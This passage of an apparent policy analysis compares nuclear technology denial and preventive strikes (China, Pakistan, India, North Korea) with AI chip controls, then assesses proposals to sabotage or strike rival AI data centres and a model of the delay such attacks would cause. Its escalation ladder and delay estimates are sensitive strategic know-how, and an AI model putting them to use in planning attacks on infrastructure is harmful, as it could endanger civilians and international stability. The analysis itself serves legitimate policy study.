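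Of the three explanations, the end of the agreement probably matters most. Failed denial left Iran able to enrich uranium, but Iran had already had that ability for almost a decade when it accepted the limits of 2015. Iran's weakness determined the timing of the attack, but there would have been much less reason to attack a weak Iran that had only 200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The prelude claim is right that denial did not prevent the use of force permanently, but it is wrong if it means that force was the only possible outcome, since the agreement was in effect between 2016 and 2018.

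The chip controls resemble the American approach to Iran before 2013 more than the agreement that replaced it, because they offer China no comparable bargain. But an American president is much less likely to find a nuclear-armed China weak enough to attack at little risk.

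## Nuclear programmes that were denied technology and never attacked

The Iraqi and Iranian programmes were both bombed, so they can show how denying technology leads to force but not how often it does. Judging how often also requires looking at programmes that other governments tried to deny technology but never attacked. The best known are those of China, Pakistan, India and North Korea. All four countries eventually tested nuclear weapons, and a rival seriously considered attacking each of them at some point.

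### China, 1959 to 1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, and the Soviet Union agreed to help. The United States had banned nearly all trade with China since the Korean War, so China depended on Moscow for nuclear technology. The Soviet aid agreement began to break down in June 1959. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that when the aid ended, Moscow had not delivered any of the key components for a planned plutonium plant or the sample bomb it had promised.

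Losing Soviet help may well have delayed China's plutonium work, since China had no plutonium for its first test. But China kept working on a plant at Lanzhou, which produced weapons-grade uranium by January 1964, and it exploded a uranium bomb that October, about five years after the Soviet Union began to withdraw its help.

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the CIA's director that President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from propaganda to a nuclear strike on a Chinese target. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called open force "unrealistic", because China might sign a ban under attack and then ignore it. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether a confrontation escalated or China quickly backed down.

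Kennedy sought that cooperation in July 1963, when his envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a bomb would make China more restrained, because the countries without one shouted the loudest.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, who had learned from the failed landing at Cuba's Bay of Pigs, asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far inland without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air attacks, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested considering nuclear weapons instead. Bundy later described all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", which is hard to reconcile with the plans.

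### Why Washington let China test

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, probably did the most to calm officials about a Chinese bomb. In October 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. Because American weapons could reach China but not the reverse, he expected China to reserve its bombs for deterring an attack.

In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on whether to attack. He concluded that an American air raid would take too many sorties. Taiwan couldn't mount one alone, and Washington couldn't hide its help. The CIA had no agents in China who could do the job. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and by then it would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also hit back at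 Taiwan or at American bases.

Johnson saw a case for attacking. He thought that without a Chinese bomb, India would lose its immediate reason to build one, and Japan might not build one either. India's test ten years later suggests he was right to count this as a benefit.

American intelligence was poor throughout. A memo in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) shows that Air Force planners warned in February 1961 that China might test that year. In August 1964 the CIA made the opposite mistake and predicted no test before the end of the year. It expected a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but Baotou was a uranium processing plant, and sabotage there would have left the bomb material untouched. That material came from Lanzhou, which Johnson's study described as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" when it had already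 been producing for three months.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that a Chinese nuclear test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their advice the same day. They left open the options of attacking if war with China broke out for other reasons and of attacking jointly with the Soviet Union. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador ten days later, without success. Johnson was also campaigning as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

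By mid-September 1964, the CIA's director was telling NATO allies to expect a Chinese nuclear test within 60 days. Bas and Coe's model predicts an attack at that point, but the United States did not attack. The model assumes that a state would rather fight than accept a rival with nuclear weapons, and by then that was no longer true of the United States.

After the test, Washington used trade controls to keep advanced goods from China's nuclear programme. This reverses the order in the prelude claim. American officials first considered force and rejected it, then relied on denial to slow the growth of an arsenal they had decided to accept.

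### Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s

Pakistan began with two routes to a bomb, and suppliers blocked one of them. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan did not have a reactor making plutonium for weapons until about 1998.

The other route was Khan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta. Pakistan bought the parts openly at first, because export lists mostly did not yet cover dual-use goods. It ordered inverters, which control the speed of the centrifuge motors, from a British company. Britain then began requiring export licences for inverters, and Pakistan's buyers turned to smaller components and other countries. The controls delayed the programme and raised its costs, but Kahuta was probably making weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s.

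The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Although the United States was the country best placed to punish Pakistan, it restored aid in 1981 and continued it until 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

India came closer to using force. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Indira Gandhi in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv in 1986–87, sought to destroy Kahuta in a joint operation with Israel. Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but her government called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". They also faced a risk of retaliation, since Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites during the 1984 crisis.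 In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they still exchange lists of them every January.

Nobody bombed Kahuta, but in 1981 bombs went off at the homes and offices of West German and Swiss businessmen who supplied Pakistan. Many people suspect Israel. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts sabotage and assassination as force against nuclear programmes, and by that definition Pakistan did not entirely escape attack.

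### India after 1974 and North Korea in 1994

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and the United States later stopped fuelling an Indian power station. These cutoffs held back India's electricity programme more than its weapons, because India already knew how to make plutonium, and in 1985 it started a larger reactor of its own. India did not test again until 1998, mostly by political choice. Pakistan, the only neighbour with much reason to attack, was weaker than India. In 2008 the supplier countries exempted India from their main rule, so they ended up accepting its bomb and selling it reactors.

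Supplier controls did even less to slow North Korea, which built its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon to a British design from the 1950s that was no longer secret. A crisis began when inspectors found irregularities and North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US defence secretary, William Perry, later said he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". But North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to make even a small strike extremely dangerous, and American commanders expected a full war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties.

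An agreement ended the crisis in October 1994. North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that were harder to use for making weapons. The freeze lasted eight years and delayed the plutonium programme for longer than denying North Korea technology had. It ended after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

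### Studies of many programmes

Four cases chosen because they were never attacked are no more representative than two that were. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the instances they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests differed widely. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same coefficient.

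Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attacks. This seems to contradict both the cases and Fuhrmann's own later account, in which the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe.

Part of the answer may be that the data set includes attacks that leaders only considered. Fear of retaliation probably matters most when leaders who are already considering an attack decide whether to go ahead. An analysis that groups China in 1964 with Iraq in 1981 would tend to obscure that effect. Many of the actual attacks also took place during wars, including British and American raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraqi raids on Iran's reactor at Bushehr. A state already at war has much less new retaliation to fear. The four cases are probably the better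 guide to a peacetime decision about China, though they are few.

Sanctions have a better record than their well-known failures suggest. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s they have mostly failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred governments from starting them. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions keeps 15 from trying. The five that go ahead are the most determined, and sanctions stop only one of them. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of 20 percent, even though the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

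The numbers fit this account. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. The profile also notes that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. But such countries often have American military protection too, so they have less need of a bomb.

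The thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that threats of sanctions can stop even an existing programme if the government depends on Washington and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up programmes under American pressure. These are probably the best examples of denial ending a programme peacefully, but they do little to support the claim that denial replaces force, because Washington was never going to bomb its own allies.

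Miller's finding also does not transfer easily to chips. China already has a large AI industry, so it is too late to deter it from starting one. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) adds that a threat of sanctions deters only if the target believes it can avoid them by showing restraint. The chip controls give China no such assurance.

### Why centrifuges became harder to deny

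Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries. He concluded that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials, and that a secret plant is extremely hard to detect. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he dates this ability to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary machine tools became good enough to make the same centrifuge.

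Bad management still stops some governments. Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that couldn't run a research programme well, and he concedes that technology controls made this weakness worse. Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. He concludes that governments should address the reasons countries want nuclear weapons.

Export controls on chips may also fail if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because China's ordinary industry will in time be good enough to reach that level. But if the American lead is what matters, China will still be behind when it can make the chips of 2022.

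### Chips compared with uranium and centrifuges

| | Weapons-grade uranium | Basic centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make them | A state with an enrichment plant | Nearly any state, on Kemp's account | A handful of companies |
| Amount that matters | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | Several thousand machines for a bomb a year | About 11,000 to train a large model in 90 days |
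| Civilian demand | Very small | Fuel for power reactors | Most of the market |
| Useful life | Indefinite | Many years | A few years at the frontier |
| Hiding them | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy singly, hard in large clusters |

Chips are much harder to make than centrifuges, so a country denied them will find it harder to build its own. But factories make millions of them for ordinary customers, and no inspector can account for them as the IAEA accounts for kilograms of uranium. Civilian demand also makes denial more expensive for sellers. A company that stopped selling centrifuge parts to Pakistan lost a few orders, while Nvidia loses one of its largest markets.

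Uranium enriched in 1980 would still work in a bomb today, but AI chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of 2020, has about a seventh of the B200's performance score, so 100,000 A100s are now equivalent to roughly 14,000 B200s. A smuggled shipment therefore matters less each year, and one leak doesn't ruin export controls. But a country cut off from new chips also soon feels the loss, which gives it a reason to act before its stock is out of date. Trained models don't age like chips, because their owner can copy the files and run them on whatever chips are left.

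### What separated attacked programmes from tolerated ones

North Korea's ability to retaliate protected it even before it had a bomb, and China has had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. Such weapons don't completely rule out an attack. In 1969, five years after China's first test, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during fighting on their border. But it didn't strike, and China's arsenal was tiny then compared with today's.

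Pakistan benefited most from having a patron, because American leaders needed its help in the war against the Soviets in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union gave China weaker protection by refusing to join the United States in acting against its nuclear programme, even though the Soviets and the Chinese were already quarrelling. China today is strong enough not to need a patron.

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one site that mattered, and Israel knew where it was. China in 1964 had several, deep inland, and the CIA misunderstood two of them. Large data centres are easy to see, but China has many, and its companies also use computing power abroad, so destroying one would achieve much less than destroying Iraq's Osirak reactor did.

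On hostility, China looks more like the countries whose rivals attacked their nuclear programmes. It is an autocracy with very different foreign policy aims from Washington's, and the two countries fought each other in Korea. This was also true in 1963, so Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings suggest that American leaders would probably have considered an attack. They did, but went no further because of what an attack would have required and because Johnson argued that a Chinese bomb was bearable.

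That argument may be harder to make about AI. Johnson could draw on nearly twenty years of experience with nuclear weapons, including the Soviet Union's behaviour after it got them. Nobody has comparable experience of a rival with AGI. The Chinese test also gave Washington a clear date after which an attack could no longer keep China from getting the bomb. AI development may offer no such date, so officials who favour an attack could go on arguing for one as long as China keeps improving its models.

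## Proposals to sabotage or strike a rival's AI data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for attacking AI projects. It starts from the judgement that no great power could live with a rival's superintelligence, whereas Robert Johnson argued in 1963 that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, when the paper came out.

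### The threat and the ladder

The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is the point at which AI systems take over AI research completely, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". A company with thousands of artificial researchers might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Its government could then develop weapons that rivals couldn't counter, perhaps including a way to disable their nuclear forces. The company might also lose control of its system, which would endanger every country. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

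Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to act on that reason. If one state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals will sabotage the project, and a state that foresees this shouldn't try. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. espionage, to find out what the rival is building
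2. covert sabotage, which spoils a training run or damages equipment without revealing who did it
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. kinetic strikes on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, against targets that have nothing to do with AI

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the case for escalating step by step. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether a milder measure was enough.

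The paper's boldest claim is that MAIM already describes the great powers' current situation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives three reasons. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

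Hendrycks and his co-authors want to preserve this vulnerability. They recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside. They advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that only a large attack could stop them. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because rivals would notice and sabotage it.

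The paper is therefore both a forecast and a recommendation, and Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it blurs the two. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, CAIS AF, called it "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action". The paper recommends that states prepare the means to disable dangerous projects and be willing to use them, though it doesn't call for bombing anyone's data centres today.

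Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In Levy's terms, MAIM is prevention, because no attack is imminent. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Accepting that argument would change the law considerably, since training a model isn't an armed attack.

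### Chip controls for terrorists, sabotage for rivals

The paper applies deterrence to rival governments and nonproliferation to terrorist groups. A government can deter a rival government because the rival has data centres, cities and armies to lose. It can't reliably deter a terrorist group that wants to make a bioweapon, so it has to keep the group from getting the necessary chips and models.

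For chips, this means tracking where they are and stopping smugglers. Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that accompanied the paper, lists some methods:

- records of who owns each chip
- tamper-evident cameras and physical inspections in data centres
- stronger enforcement of export controls, with larger penalties
- proof that owners have really destroyed or retired obsolete chips
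- security features on the chips themselves

Hendrycks compares AI chips to the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States benefits if Russia keeps track of its nuclear material, and every major power likewise benefits if the others keep track of their chips. He distinguishes such tracking from denying compute to powerful states, which he calls "worth considering" but not the paper's focus.

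The replacement and prelude claims both concern a single rival. Under MAIM, denial and the threat of force operate at the same time against different opponents. The chip controls wouldn't be aimed mainly at China, so sabotage of a Chinese project might be necessary even if the controls were working perfectly.

The actual American controls target a great power, and they may hinder the inspections that MAIM needs. A Chinese company that has smuggled in some of its chips has good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres, even if it isn't working on superintelligence. To follow the paper's plan, Washington might have to choose between slowing China's AI development and being able to monitor it closely.

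### Where attack does follow denial

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, came closer to treating chip controls as a prelude to force in a 2023 article for *Time*. He called for an international moratorium on training the most powerful AI, with governments tracking every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, he recommended that the others be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Unlike US export controls, the moratorium was meant to stop everyone, including American companies.

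In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published with four colleagues in 2025, chip controls have left China short of compute, and Chinese agents steal the leading model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power into a well-guarded zone. Later, as the race tightens, American officials draw up contingency plans that include physical attacks on Chinese data centres.

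AI 2027 is a forecast told as fiction, and Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, suggests reading it as both. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that much of it is guesswork. The scenario shows how an informed group thinks officials might reason, but it isn't evidence that any government has such plans. A government that had one might not intend to use it, as the Joint Chiefs' unused plan of 1963 shows.

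The country that is behind could also attack. Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, imagines in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that the United States is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. He speculates, without giving probabilities, that Chinese leaders might consider strikes on American data centres, or that fear of such strikes might lead to a deal.

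Abecassis offers limited evidence from tabletop exercises based on AI 2027 and a similar scenario. People playing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down but carried on. He has yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes stopped AI development altogether, but he notes that the sample is small.

### Knowing when to strike

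A government that enforces a limit by sabotage has to know when its rival is approaching it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. Spies and satellites can find chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a way to learn from less data might matter just as much and is far harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly to detect, that governments would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories, and that spying on a project to judge its progress looks much like spying to steal it.

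Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms, because bids for superintelligence will be rare. Suppose China has 100 large AI projects, one of which is such a bid. Suppose also that American analysts recognise a real bid 90 percent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 5 percent of the time. On average, they would raise about five false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so an alarm would have about a 15 percent chance of being correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit companies doing something else, such as building a national cloud service.

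Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that it comes from the race itself, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would strike early or by mistake anyway, and that MAIM at least gives them reasons to talk and to allow inspections.

That is only a partial answer, because although governments would misjudge each other without MAIM too, a misjudgement does more harm if everyone has already accepted sabotage as the normal response. Abecassis also finds the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get inspections, but until they have inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary commercial data centres, but he doubts that states would give in to such blackmail.

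### The missing red line

Even with perfect information, a government wouldn't know which development was intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but the United States could approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which China would consider worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They say rivals should step in if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without human help. They cite projections that going from a recursion to superintelligence would take months or years, which would leave time to act. Abecassis thinks a recursion might go faster, and that waiting for one leaves very little margin for error.

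The bigger difficulty is that companies will probably automate their research gradually. If AI systems do a fifth of the work one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after, with people still formally in charge, it isn't obvious when the company has crossed the line, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it even harder to tell. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model can improve a good deal after its initial training.

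Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond to a given level of damage. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, and that this uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

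These comparisons show that a vague threat can deter. In each of them, however, the forbidden act is an event, and the uncertainty is about how serious it has to be to provoke a response. A Russian commander can avoid crossing the line by keeping his aircraft out of NATO airspace, but an AI company has no equally simple way to avoid it, because the work that would cross it is a continuation of its normal business.

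Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which other governments could monitor more easily. This would combine sabotage with technology denial, since force would back up a limit on computing power. The world would also lose some of the benefits of AI, and a country would face threats over data centres that might never produce anything dangerous.

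### Retaliation

The threat of retaliation could deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous for China than a cyberattack. Chinese leaders who believed the American threat might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, in which case MAIM would fail because the United States had deterred the sabotage.

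Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to show that deterrence works without precise red lines. The example can't help their case much, because if the threat is effective despite being vague, it also protects American data centres from the open cyberattacks on the third step of the ladder.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A few strikes would be feasible, it says, but the victim would still have most of its computing power and a strong reason to hit back.

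Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM starts with mild measures and needn't reach the dangerous ones. They add that covert sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody finds out who did it. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Opinion may well change, and covert sabotage is easier to imagine than a missile attack. But milder measures are less likely to stop a determined government, and the measures that might work are the ones a nuclear-armed victim is most likely to retaliate against. Escalating in steps helps if the rival backs down early. If the rival repairs the damage and continues, each further step is riskier for the attacker, and eventually its threats to go further stop being believable.

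Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict, assuming that the United States is ahead. He multiplies three probabilities: a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war.

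The same numbers also imply a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. The two countries could then go on sabotaging each other without fighting openly, as the players did in the tabletop exercises, so this isn't a 17 percent chance of nuclear war. But on Delaney's figures, the United States refuses to back down two times out of five when sabotage causes a serious delay. He offers the three figures as personal judgements. If each were ten points higher, the chance of MAIM working would rise to 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would fall to 15 percent.

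### Disarming a rival instead of punishing it

The name MAIM suggests a comparison with nuclear deterrence that most critics think fails. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line and a high chance that retaliation succeeds. They conclude that four are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful.

The most important difference is the incentive to strike first. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side gains by striking first, because the victim keeps enough weapons to destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, a country strikes first to disarm its rival before the rival has superintelligence, and it may lose the ability to do so if it waits too long. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. In the earlier RAND commentary, he and his colleagues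 warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A threat to disarm a rival may also be too weak to deter it. Rehman and colleagues observe that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 10 to a government and the project costs 1. If sabotage only ruins the project, going ahead is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 90 percent chance of succeeding. If the attacker also does separate damage worth 10 whenever it stops the project, the threshold falls to 45 percent.

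A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the sabotage is almost certain to work, which Abecassis doubts, or if the attacker threatens things besides the AI project. The second approach is closer to nuclear deterrence, but it takes both countries straight to the highest level of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics take the comparison too seriously. They meant it as a teaching aid, and MAIM depends on the particular weaknesses of AI projects, not on retaliation. It also does not have to stop every attempt. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If it refused to talk and kept strengthening its defences, other countries would know it had hostile intentions.

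The first point seems right, because a threat that only makes a dangerous project slower and more expensive can still be useful, as long as it doesn't start a war. But treating strong defences as proof of hostility is a serious mistake. Any government that expects sabotage has reason to protect its data centres, whatever it plans to do with them. Iran put centrifuges inside mountains, for example, which was consistent with both a weapons programme and a fear of being bombed.

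The two sides give opposite advice on defences. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI systems, promise not to attack Chinese ones, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends more resilient AI infrastructure, along with better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that cannot cripple its rival's AI in one attack has little reason to try.

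Which advice is better depends mostly on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly and in many small steps, with no single advance giving one country complete superiority. Sabotage would then gain little, and resilience makes sense. But if an intelligence recursion could produce an overwhelming advantage within months, rivals of a well-defended project would have to choose between submitting and launching a much larger attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this would be extremely dangerous, but it is much less clear that governments would agree in advance to leave their most valuable industry open to attack.

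### What governments have said and done

Officials don't appear to share the paper's view that they already live under MAIM. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most accounts he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition rather than a sudden strategic defeat, and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If this is right, neither side currently has the fear that would lead to sabotage, although secret plans wouldn't show up in such reports.

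Delaney notes that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. But data centres have already been physically attacked in wartime. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Amazon reported structural damage, power disruption, and water damage from firefighting.

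Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack in the Emirates badly impaired two of the three zones at once, and banks, payment companies and other businesses lost services. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

Iran's strikes show that a state at war may hit commercial data centres in a third country and doesn't need advanced weapons to do so. They provide much less evidence about MAIM, because these data centres mostly served ordinary cloud customers and nobody has shown that the attack was meant to stop an AI project. Iran was also already under heavy bombardment, so it had far less new retaliation to fear than China would if it attacked the United States in peacetime.

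They are also a poor guide to how much a strike would set back AI development. A bank can move its records to another region in days, but a developer whose training run needs thousands of closely linked chips would have trouble finding another cluster that size.

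## How much delay an attack on data centres would buy

A country that lost most of its AI data centres could still recover quickly if it kept getting new chips. That matters for MAIM because a threat of sabotage is a weak deterrent if the damage lasts only a few months. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates that even extensive attacks on computing power would set either the United States or China back by roughly one to five years.

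### How the delay model works

The delay model starts with the AI system that the attacker wants to prevent, such as a superintelligence, and the amount of "effective compute" needed to train it. Effective compute combines the number of calculations with the quality of the algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the calculations, every chip provides twice as much effective compute.

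The next part of the model forecasts each country's compute, using figures for world growth from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, and the model assumes that this share has fallen to 9 percent by the time of an attack.

A third part links compute to better algorithms. With more chips, researchers can run more experiments and, increasingly, more AI systems that help with the research. A country that loses chips therefore has less compute for training, and its algorithms also improve more slowly.

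The model treats an attack simply as lost compute. The user chooses how much the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip production, whether it keeps attacking and whether the victim pools its surviving compute. The delay is how much later the victim reaches its goal than it would have without the attack. The model doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or what the victim would do in return.

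### Why lost chips matter less than lost production

In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's current compute hardly changes when it reaches superintelligence, because more compute is installed each year than the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, its stock triples every year, and it needs 900 units to build the system its rival fears. Without an attack, it reaches 900 in two years. If an attack destroys 90 of the 100 units but doesn't affect the supply of new chips, the country still adds 200 units in the first year and 600 in the second. After two years it has 810 units instead of 900, and it makes up the difference in about a month.

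Now suppose the attacker spares the 100 units and cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent. The country adds 20 units in the first year, then 60, 180 and 540. It reaches 900 at the end of the fourth year, two years later than it otherwise would have.

The country loses 90 units once from the first attack, and that loss matters less as its stock grows. The second attack makes it lose 180 units in the first year, 540 in the next and 1,620 in the third.

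The delay also depends on when the attack happens. The table gives the delay in months, using the same numbers and assuming that compute grows smoothly through the year.

| When the attack comes | 90% of existing compute lost | 90% of new supply lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the goal | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| One year before | 3 | 21 | 25 |
| One month before | 7 | 6 | 25 |

Cutting supply delays the country much less just before it reaches its goal, because it already has nearly all the chips it needs. Destroying existing chips causes a longer delay then, though still a short one. If the attacker does both, the country always has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had. This delays it by 25 months, the time its stock takes to grow tenfold at this rate.

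The delay model is far more detailed than this example, but its results have a similar pattern. The longest delay from attacking chip production is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking large data centres. Achieving this delay requires attacking early, and the benefit fades at about the time powerful AI systems provide real evidence of danger. Attacking both data centres and production doesn't raise the maximum delay much, but it remains useful for longer.

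Force would be hard to use as a last resort, because a government would have to attack chip factories years before it could show its allies or its own voters that the rival's project was dangerous. If it waited for proof, it would have to attack the data centres as well. Attacking both would mean hitting several dozen sites, which would be extremely hard to do against a nuclear power.

In the most damaging scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the rival's compute and then 90 percent of whatever the rival adds each month, which would be more like a continuing war than a strike. Even so, no scenario produces a delay of more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. A related run cuts the leading company's present and future compute by 90 percent and also hits chip production. The delay in that run is about seven and a half years for an early attack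 but only six months for one just before training would have finished. The range of one to five years is therefore a rough summary, because the delay depends heavily on timing.

### Pooling what survives

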